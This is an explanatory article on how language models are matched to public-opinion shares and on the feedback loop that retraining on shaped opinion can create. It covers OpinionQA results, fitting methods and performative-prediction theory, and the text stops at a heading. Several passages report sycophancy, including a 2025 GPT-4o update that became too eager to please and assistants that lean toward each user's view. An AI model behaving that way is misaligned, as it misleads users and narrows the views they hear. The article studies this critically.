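# Feedback between public opinion and language models matched to it

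## What it means to match a model to public opinion, and why the match can feed back

Suppose pollsters ask a country's adults whether cities should close more streets to cars, and 60% answer yes and 40% no. A language model matched to that population answers in the same proportions. If a hundred people ask it the question in separate conversations, it answers yes to about sixty of them and no to about forty. This aim is called distributional pluralism, and a model trained or prompted to meet it is a matched model (researchers also say "distributionally aligned").

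People who use such a model may change their opinions because of its answers. If they do, the next poll will measure opinions that the model helped to form, and a developer who fits a new version to that poll will carry the old model's influence into the new one. Working out how strong this feedback is, and whether public opinion can still change as easily as before, requires both mathematics and knowledge of how people behave.

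*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it matches a chosen reference population, meaning that it is as likely as that population to give a particular response to a given prompt. The paper also describes two other aims. Under Overton pluralism, which borrows the political term for the range of views a public finds acceptable, the model presents all the reasonable answers, regardless of how many people hold each one. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a viewpoint on request, such as that of a political party or a school of ethics.

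Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The right side is the opinion share, the fraction of people in group g who give that answer. Whether a model matches public opinion therefore depends on the choice of g. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still matches the overall 50–50 split, but it is badly wrong about each group. The right side is also only an estimate, which shifts with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the date of the survey.

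Researchers first wanted this kind of match mainly for measurement and simulation. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared the share of Americans who chose each option with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to it. They offered the comparison as a probe and warned developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Sorensen and colleagues list uses such as piloting a survey on simulated respondents. In that setting, researchers read the output but the population never sees it, so nothing feeds back. Feedback becomes possible when a developer applies the same aim to an assistant that the population consults.

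### One answer drawn at random, or the shares for everyone

An assistant can reflect a 60–40 split in public opinion on closing streets in two ways. It can choose an answer at random for each user, so that about 60% hear the case for closing streets and the rest hear the case against. Or it can tell every user that 60% of people are in favor and 40% are opposed.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a model should tell users what share of people holds each opinion. In their example, 80% of people believe the Earth is round, 10% believe it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that draws answers in those proportions will confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Their objection also applies when every opinion is legitimate, because a user who hears only one learns nothing about the others.

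On a strict reading, a model that states the shares is not distributionally pluralistic, because hardly any poll respondent would answer that way. Wagner and Abend themselves place stating the shares closer to Overton pluralism. The label matters little for feedback, because users see something derived from the population's opinions whether the model states the shares or gives answers in those shares. The choice does affect accuracy. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested were better at describing a group's opinion shares than at producing answers in those shares.

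People have reasons to react differently to the two ways of delivering answers, and that difference could affect the overall split of opinion. If answers are drawn at random, 40% of the sixty supporters, or twenty-four people, hear the case against, and 60% of the forty opponents, also twenty-four people, hear the case in favor. If both sides are equally easy to persuade, the same number of people switch in each direction, so the split stays at 60–40 even though many individuals have changed sides.

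It is fairly clear that a single answer can sway a person's opinion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) had participants read advice for or against pushing one man off a bridge to save five others. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument attached, 70% of those advised to push him judged it right, against 27% of those advised not to. The model was an early ChatGPT that had not been matched to public opinion, but it advised some people one way and some the other, much as a model that draws its answers at random would.

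Stated shares affect people differently. Everyone receives the same message, so a tendency to follow the majority pushes the forty opponents toward yes without pushing anyone toward no. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, told 234 Americans that public support for a policy was at a randomly chosen level between 20% and 80%. Raising the reported figure from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was clearest for free trade, on which many participants had no firm view. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that people might follow a majority because they want to be accepted or to be on the winning side, because they take the majority's view as evidence about what is right, or because they come to accept an outcome they now expect.

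People who learn the majority opinion do not always move toward it. LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes research on vaccination polls in which seeing the majority's opinion changed attitudes little overall, though people who revised their estimate of what others thought tended to move toward the majority. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) examines an online community that discloses its majority verdict partway through a discussion. Newcomers who arrived after the disclosure did not conform as a group, and some dissented openly. Stating what share of people hold each view might also encourage a minority whose members had underestimated their numbers.

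Actual conversations complicate both deliveries, because users reveal what they think and assistants tend to lean toward it. In the extreme case, all sixty supporters hear yes and all forty opponents hear no. The model's answers match the population exactly, but no user hears the other case, whereas twenty-four people on each side would have heard it under a random draw. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) centers its criticism of population-level matching on this problem. A developer can certify that the answers match the public on average while each user hears only their own view.

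### How the loop closes

The full cycle has four steps:

1. Pollsters measure opinion and find, say, 60% in favor and 40% against.
2. Developers fit a model to those shares.
3. People use the model, and some of them change their views or keep views they would otherwise have dropped.
4. Pollsters measure opinion again, and developers fit the next version to the new shares.

Retraining means fitting a new version of a model to data gathered after the previous version went into use. Forecasters face a similar feedback problem when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, which theorists call performative prediction.

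The random draw showed how a perfect match could leave the total unchanged, but that balance is easily upset when opinion shifts. Suppose new evidence about the effects of car-free streets would by itself bring opinion to 50–50, while the model still answers 60–40 in favor because its developers fitted it to last year's poll. Of every hundred people, twenty of the fifty supporters hear the case against, and thirty of the fifty opponents hear the case in favor. If both groups are equally easy to persuade, more people switch to support than to opposition, which moves opinion back toward the old majority. An outdated match therefore slows change, even if it was exact when developers made it.

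A model that overstates the majority view, a tendency called sharpening, pushes people toward that view even when opinion is otherwise stable. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal and 40 oppose it, and the model argues in favor 70% of the time and against 30% of the time. If each person asks once, on average 18 supporters will hear the case against and 28 opponents will hear the case in favor.

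Opinion can return to the model in more than one way. Santurkar and colleagues list three groups whose views shape a model: the internet users who write its training text, the crowdworkers who rate its answers and the designers who build it. People in all three groups may also have used an earlier version.

New surveys are the most direct channel but usually a slow one, since developers must wait for someone to ask the question again. Developers have begun to run their own surveys. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank candidate replies to value-laden prompts, compared the rankings with its Model Spec (the written framework for how its models should behave), and adopted some changes as a result. The participants judged how a model should respond rather than giving their own views on topics such as abortion or traffic,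 but the public's preferences, including any that chatbots have already shaped, can still reach a later model this way.

User ratings can affect a model much faster. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It began to withdraw the update three days after release because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI said this feedback can favor agreeable replies. Ratings are therefore a rather distorted measure of opinion, since a user may approve of a reply simply because it agrees with them.

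The third channel is new text. People write articles, posts and comments, sometimes with a model's help or after talking to one, and developers later train models on that text. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the standard training objective for language models encourages a model to reproduce answers in proportion to how often they appear in the text. But how often an answer appears in text doesn't show how many people hold it. Wagner and Abend note that writers dwell on the unusual and that dominant perspectives are overrepresented. This channel generally takes effect only when developers train on newly collected text, and it is the hardest to close. For example, the method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates opinion shares from a population's demographic make-up without training on any survey answers. That closes the survey channel, but the underlying language model has still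 learned from what people write.

Public opinion reaches a model with a different delay through each channel, so one model can reflect last month's ratings, a survey from two years ago and text from a decade or more.

Whether the loop matters in practice depends on whether the model moves opinion, whether the moved opinion reaches the next model, and whether the cycle amplifies the change or lets it fade. Each question needs its own evidence. A persuasive chatbot produces no loop if its effect wears off before the next measurement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments, and the shifts were larger two weeks later than right after the talks. However, the study was small, and a model matched to public opinion has no instruction to persuade. A loop can also exist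 and be harmless if each round passes on only a small part of the previous round's influence.

### The capacity to change its mind

Stable opinion shares are a poor test of whether the feedback loop does damage. A 60–40 split that lasts thirty years could mean that people keep weighing the question and disagreeing, or that they have stopped reconsidering it. A better test is a society's capacity to change its mind, which has three observable parts: minority views survive, opinion responds to new reasons, and a mistaken consensus can be reversed.

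The survival of minority views is the easiest to check, in people and in models, provided one looks separately at the answers few people give. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70–20–10 across three options and a model that predicts 70–30–0. By a common measure of distance between distributions, the error is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. This loss matters because a view can't win anyone over later if nobody voices it any longer.

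Responding to reasons is more demanding, because opinion can move a great deal for no good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish a model that changes its position because of new evidence or a new argument from one that gives way because the user insisted, and the same distinction applies to a public. When Krügel and colleagues removed the arguments from ChatGPT's advice and left only the recommendation, 77% of those advised to push the man judged it right, compared with 23% of those advised against it. These results were not statistically different from those with arguments. Participants changed their judgments readily, but the arguments seem to have had little effect. A proper test would give people relevant new evidence and compare how far opinion moves with and without the model in use.

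Reversal concerns the case where most people are wrong. Researchers can test it by starting from a false majority belief, supplying the evidence against it, and measuring whether and how quickly the majority gives way. If a belief stays dominant even though the reasons for it have changed, the failure is called lock-in. Large shifts in opinion also happen without language models. Rothschild and Malhotra cite the rise in American support for gay marriage from 37% to 58% in less than ten years, which was too fast to be explained entirely by younger generations replacing older ones. They suggest that some of the rise may have been a bandwagon effect. If so, people's habit of following majorities can keep an old view dominant until enough people have left it, and then speed up the change among the rest.

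A model could do well on one part and badly on the others. For example, a model that kept every opinion's share fixed would protect minorities perfectly but prevent any change of mind. A shrinking minority is also not always a loss. If the share of people who think the Earth is flat falls from 10% to 2% because people looked at the evidence, the society has used its capacity to change its mind. It keeps that capacity as long as the remaining 2% can still make their case and be answered.

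## How models are fitted to survey answers and how closely they match

To match a model to public opinion, developers first need to find out how the model would answer survey questions. They usually give it the pollsters' own multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this with Pew questions in 2023, and later researchers have used close variants of it.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers show the model a question with its options labeled with letters, such as A, B and C, and look up each letter's probability of being the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. If a question has two options, and A has a probability of 0.45 and B has 0.05, the model's split is 90–10.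 This gives the whole split at once, without asking the model the question hundreds of times.

### Measuring the distance

The next step is to compare the model's split with the survey's. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one split into the other. For N options in a natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", it is

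$$W(P_H, P_M) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_H(k) - F_M(k) \right|$$

Here F_H(k) is the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, and F_M(k) is the model's total probability for the same options. With two options, the sum has one term. If 60% of people say yes and the model's probability of yes is 90%, the distance is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. To get a score, Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by N − 1, its largest possible value, and subtract the result from 1. The score in this example is 0.7, and a perfect match would score 1. They then average the scores over all questions.

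The order of the options matters when there are more than two. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is at a distance of 1, and one that always answers "not at all" is at a distance of 3. Measures that ignore the order would rate both models equally wrong.

A distance doesn't show the direction of the error. If the public splits 60–40, a model that splits 90–10 and one that splits 30–70 are both 0.3 away. The first exaggerates the majority and the second reverses it, so they would push public opinion in opposite directions. Researchers studying feedback therefore need to look at the splits as well as the distances.

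### Training on human ratings sharpened the answers

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset that combines the questions from 15 Pew polls with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

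The models trained further on human feedback, to make them more helpful, generally matched survey answers less closely than base models, which have learned only to continue text. The clearest case was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. To find out whose views it was exaggerating, the researchers made an artificial version of each political group's answers, concentrated on the group's most common choice. The model's answers resembled the versions for liberals and moderates, whose majority views are not always the country's.

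Sharpening made the match worse even for the groups the model leaned toward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for liberals, while the base model davinci scored 0.774. For very conservative people, the scores were 0.661 and 0.772.

Rewards can sharpen a model by favoring the majority answer, even if all the raters report their views honestly. Suppose 60% of the public would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and a model earns a reward whenever its answer agrees with that of a randomly chosen person. A model that always says yes will agree 60% of the time, while one that says yes 60% of the time will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training on this reward therefore favors always saying yes. Real raters also judge tone and usefulness, so this can explain only part of the sharpening.

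Some groups matched poorly with every model, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the crowdworkers in OpenAI's published account were 65 or over. When they told the models to answer as a member of a given group, most models improved slightly, but the groups with the worst match generally still matched less well than others.

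Those models are long out of date, but *Demographic Pluralism*, a 2026 paper by a team at Amazon, found the same tendency in newer ones. The team used a version of GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and national answer shares, with 2,088 questions, 131 countries and 28,763 country-question pairs. In 56.8% of the pairs, no option had more than 60% support. When the team simply asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, how people in a country would answer such questions, the model put too much probability on one option. In one example, it concentrated on a single choice even though the most popular answer had only 30% support.

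### Training a model on the shares themselves

The most direct remedy is to make the survey's shares the training target. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with OpinionQA and a small model from Meta, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Training adjusted the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_{x}\sum_{y} P_H(y \mid x)\,\log P_M(y \mid x)$$

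where P_H and P_M are again the human share and the model's probability for each answer. For a public that splits 60–40, a 90–10 model has a loss of about 0.98 (with natural logarithms). A 60–40 model has a loss of about 0.67, which is the lowest possible. Unlike the reward for agreement, this loss penalizes a model for leaving out the minority.

Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 across the dataset before training. After training, it was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

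Jo compared this result with a simpler fix, changing the model's temperature, which makes all the probabilities more even or more concentrated without changing their order. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, slightly better than training, but this requires already having the human answers the model is meant to predict.

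Jo also trained separate versions of the model on eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, and tested each version on the other topics. The match improved in nearly every combination. Training on politics or on COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions. Training a model on a poll about one subject can thus change its answers on subjects that the pollsters never asked about, and any feedback could spread in the same way.

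Training made the model less accurate on most of the subjects Jo checked in a general knowledge test. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability across the letters A, B and C made it worse at questions where only one letter is right. It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to larger models.

### Building a population from simulated groups

Developers often have no survey to train on. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* does without one, in five steps:

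1. Choose the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and a language model selects from education, religion and ethnicity.
2. Form every combination of these attributes and estimate its size from public statistics. If 20% of people are over 65 and half are women, the estimate for women over 65 is 10%. A language model then removes implausible combinations.
3. Write a short description of a typical member of each group, and generate several different viewpoints that people in the group might hold.
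4. Give the model each viewpoint together with the survey question, and read off its probabilities for the options.
5. Average the results within each group, and then across the groups.

The team scored the method with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average and ignores the order of the options. In its standard form, the distance between a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split is 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the base of the logarithm. The table gives average distances on GlobalOpinionQA, so lower is better. Modular Pluralism is an earlier method that combines several models, each trained on texts from a different community.

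| Model | Asked directly | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

Demographic Pluralism had the lowest distance with all four models, but its errors were still large, roughly the size of predicting a 90–10 split when the public is split 60–40. Training on real survey shares can reduce the distance further. On a test set of new questions, a method by Cao and colleagues that uses this training had a distance of 0.217 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the trained model's distance was 0.539, about twice that of Demographic Pluralism.

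Much of the improvement came from allowing people in the same group to disagree. The team checked this with Qwen2.5-7B on the countries where it had individual survey responses. The average distance from the national shares fell from 0.314 with one viewpoint per group to 0.211 with several.

Counting every group equally gave a slightly better match than weighting the groups by their estimated size. Weighting by size would give the best match if the estimates for each group and its size were accurate. But the team found that the method tended to make larger errors on larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the worst estimates. A close national match therefore doesn't guarantee equally accurate estimates for the groups. On the subset with individual responses, the average distance was 0.267 for the groups and 0.211 for the countries.

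### Predicting what people do

Models might also reproduce human behavior other than survey answers. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether feedback training makes models better or worse at predicting people's choices in games. They used 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They call the further-trained models "aligned", a term that here does not refer to matching opinion shares.

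The human data were 10,050 decisions from games that can last several rounds. In one game, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends messages to a buyer, who decides in each of 20 rounds whether to buy. The researchers gave each model the history up to a decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, much as other researchers do with survey options. They then measured how well those probabilities correlated with people's choices. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the feedback-trained model in 22. When both models received the same plain text, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the feedback-trained model.

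The result was the opposite in simpler settings. Feedback-trained models did better by about four to one in single-round games and by about two to one in choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to expect the behavior people approve of. This works when people act as textbooks recommend, but fails once they start to retaliate, return favors and build reputations.

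Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback matched survey answers less closely than models without that training. This may be because contested questions have no answer that everyone approves of, so a model that favors approved answers will leave out the views of part of the public.

### What a good score leaves open

A model can match a survey closely and still be out of date. To test how training carries over between topics, Jo used polls from 2016 to 2019 and questions about COVID-19 from 2020. The Amazon team checked its group estimates against Pew surveys from 2002 to 2022 and a wave of the World Values Survey that ended in 2022. Opinion can change a lot over such periods. A model that perfectly matched American views on gay marriage before support rose would have been 21 points off within ten years, even though it would still have scored perfectly against the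 old poll.

A match on multiple-choice questions also doesn't guarantee a match in conversation. Jo asked the model eight open questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, both before and after it was trained on OpinionQA. He collected 100 replies to each and saw no clear difference between the two sets. The training had changed which letter the model would choose, but apparently little else. This gap is serious for feedback because users read the replies and never see the probabilities of the letters.

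Santurkar and colleagues saw a related gap between the two formats. Developers had encouraged some of the models not to take sides on contentious issues, yet these models declined to answer survey questions as little as 1–2% of the time. Survey results alone could therefore greatly overstate how willing the models are to take a side in a conversation.

It is also harder to match answers that the model has to write out. Jo tried this with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people give short answers to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." He measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution of answers equal to people's. On unseen questions, training reduced this distance only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and for a fifth of them the trained model still produced none of the answers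 people had given. Training also damaged other abilities. The model began to break off about a third of its short stories, and it told the first half of a joke without the punchline.

Researchers also choose different populations to match. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research on pluralistic models up to October 2026 and sorted the eligible studies by target population. Of 18 entries for distributional pluralism, ten concerned countries or regions, five smaller groups and three a population as a whole. Smaller groups give a more specific target but a less reliable one, because each estimate is based on fewer respondents. No single set of answers can match two groups that disagree, so an assistant with users in many countries would need either one target for everyone or a different target for each group.

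### What widely used assistants are trained to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on how their assistants should handle contested questions, and it sets aims other than matching public opinion. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives rules that don't depend on how many people hold each view. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It should follow the evidence when asked whether the Earth is flat, and say clearly that slavery is wrong when asked whether slavery should be legal.

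One passage gives public opinion some influence. Under it, the assistant should give each side of a topic attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A view that gains supporters could therefore get more space in the answers, which might win it more supporters. This link is much weaker than matching a model to public opinion, because evidence also counts and the passage doesn't specify whose acceptance matters.

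OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

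OpenAI chose to have models follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in that order of authority. In an earlier explanation of its approach, it wrote that it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions for everyone. Matching a model to public opinion might seem to be another way to avoid this, since the public would then supply the answers.

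Anthropic has a written constitution for its assistant, Claude, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with that document. The company warns that Claude's behavior may not always follow it. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models on character traits that include discussing political topics as fairly as possible, avoiding strong partisan stances where reasonable people can disagree, and not producing rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

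According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic also instructs Claude not to offer political opinions unasked and to be able to describe opposing views as their supporters would. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Being even-handed is different from matching public opinion. If the public splits 90–10, a matched model that gives one answer per user will give the minority's answer to one user in ten. An even-handed assistant will present both cases to every user, whatever the split.

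Judging by their makers' descriptions, ChatGPT and Claude are not matched models. Research on how such assistants affect opinion can show that people respond to what a chatbot tells them, but the full feedback loop for matched models is so far a projection from models built for other purposes.

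## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

Matched language models are recent, but forecasters have long dealt with people who react to forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the problem to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. He reasoned that people would act on any forecast that had enough authority and reach, and their actions would change the outcome. In the 1950s, social scientists asked more narrowly whether a published election forecast can come true if voters react to it.

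### A forecast that comes true after publication

Suppose 60% of voters intend to vote yes in a referendum. If a pollster who knows this keeps it private, the result is 60%. Now suppose the pollster publishes a forecast and some voters side with the underdog, so that each point above 50% in the forecast lowers the yes vote by 0.4 points. A forecast of 60% leads to a result of 56%, and a forecast of 56% leads to 57.6%, so both forecasts are wrong. A forecast of about 57.1% would match the result.

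Two papers published in 1954 showed that such a forecast exists under very general conditions. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made the argument for market prices, and Herbert Simon made it for elections. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the result that follows, both between 0 and 1. A forecast that comes true satisfies

$$R(p) = p$$

On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, a forecast comes true wherever the response curve R meets the diagonal. At the left edge, where the forecast is 0, the curve must be on or above the diagonal, because a result can't be below 0. At the right edge, where the forecast is 1, it must be on or below the diagonal, because a result can't exceed 1. A continuous curve can't get from one side to the other without touching the diagonal, so at least one forecast comes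 true, whether voters prefer winners or underdogs.

The theorem doesn't specify which number to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster can calculate it only by knowing the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in more realistic economic models, even otherwise well-behaved ones, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. The curve may also be discontinuous. If many voters care only about which side is ahead, the election result jumps when the forecast passes 50%, and the curve can cross the diagonal without touching it.

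There may also be several forecasts that would come true. Suppose 20% of voters always vote yes, 20% always vote no, and the remaining 60% follow the forecast. These followers all vote no if the forecast is 40% or lower and all vote yes if it is 60% or higher, and their support rises steadily in between. The curve then meets the diagonal at 20%, 50% and 80%. Each of these forecasts would be exactly right, although the voters' convictions are the same in all three cases. The 50% forecast is unstable. If the pollster publishes 52% and then keeps replacing the forecast with the result it would produce, the forecast rises to 56%, 68% and then 80%. Starting from 48%, it falls to 44%, 32% and then 20%.

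This kind of public can get stuck. Suppose it has settled at 80%, and new evidence turns half of the committed yes voters into committed no voters. Committed opponents now outnumber committed supporters by 30% to 10%, but the followers still see a large majority for yes and keep voting for it. Support falls only to 70% and stays there, a simple case of lock-in.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. In his model, a group made up almost entirely of trackers will fulfill any public prediction it fully believes, even if the forecaster had no correct private prediction. A group with a significant share of hermits settles at an equilibrium that doesn't depend on what anyone announced. A matched model would therefore be most likely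 to make its own predictions come true on questions where people mainly want to agree with others.

### From a published forecast to a deployed model

A curve with a single forecast on one axis can't describe a language model, which gives many answers to many people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, extended the idea to machine learning. In it, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. The function D, called the distribution map, takes the place of the response curve. For a matched model, D(θ) would be the survey answers people give after using the model.

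The quality of a model depends on a loss ℓ(z; θ), which measures the model's error on a piece of data z. A stable point is a model with the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The data on the right come from the model already in use, and the search for a better θ treats them as fixed. A developer who retrains on those data gets the same model back. An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

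$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without a prediction, and each percentage point the prediction is above 50% raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal prediction, which minimizes the average squared error on individual tosses, is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher prediction is less accurate about the coin's bias, but it makes the coin less random, so the tosses are easier to predict.

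Opinions have the same property, because a public that agrees is easier to predict than a divided one. With the cross-entropy loss that Jo used to train a model on survey shares, the lowest possible loss is 0.67 for a public that splits 60–40 and about 0.06 for one that splits 99–1. A developer who wanted to minimize loss after deployment would have a reason to steer people toward agreement. Ordinary retraining isn't designed to do this, because it treats the latest data as fixed, but it can still change opinion as a side effect.

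A stable point is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can confirm stability by retraining on the current data and seeing whether the model changes. Confirming optimality requires knowing what data every other possible model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data seen there give the developer no reason to change the model.

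### When repeated retraining settles down

Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move a given distance, the data move at most ε times as far, measured by the Wasserstein distance. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.

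The proof compares two models before and after retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss is steep around its minimum, this moves the best model by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero, and retraining converges to the same model from every starting model.

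For a single yes/no question and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that a one-point change in the model's share must change the public's share by less than one point. The referendum with underdog voters meets this condition because each point in the forecast moves the result by 0.4 points. Repeated forecasts run 60%, 56%, 57.6% and 57.0%, approaching 57.1%, and the pollster never needs to know the response curve. The public with many followers doesn't meet the condition, because between 40% and 60% each point in the forecast moves the result by three points.

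If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when the prediction is lower. With each retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A public that unanimously rejected whichever side the model favored would produce this cycle.

When the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal points are close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss changes with the data. So if people hardly react to the model, a developer loses little accuracy by simply retraining.

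Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption that predictions influence people only weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students just above it, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome a lot. Opinion could jump in a similar way if people respond to which side has the majority but not to how large the majority is.

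When predictions strongly influence what they predict, finding a stable point may also be impractical even when one exists. Other researchers have shown that the general problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems with no known fast solution. Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this difficulty in a companion paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by letting the developer choose at random among several versions of a model. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that all the versions produced. They prove that common training methods, such as gradient descent, lead to a stable mixture however people respond, as long as the method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

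Trying out versions is expensive, and Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer method needs roughly d log(1/e) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and e the permitted error, far fewer than earlier methods needed for high accuracy. However, the guarantee assumes a convex loss, while language models have non-convex losses and billions of parameters. The result is therefore more useful for a small model that predicts a few opinion shares than for retraining a whole assistant. It also doesn't show which opinions the public will hold once the mixture is stable.

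### What retraining converges to when influence is strong

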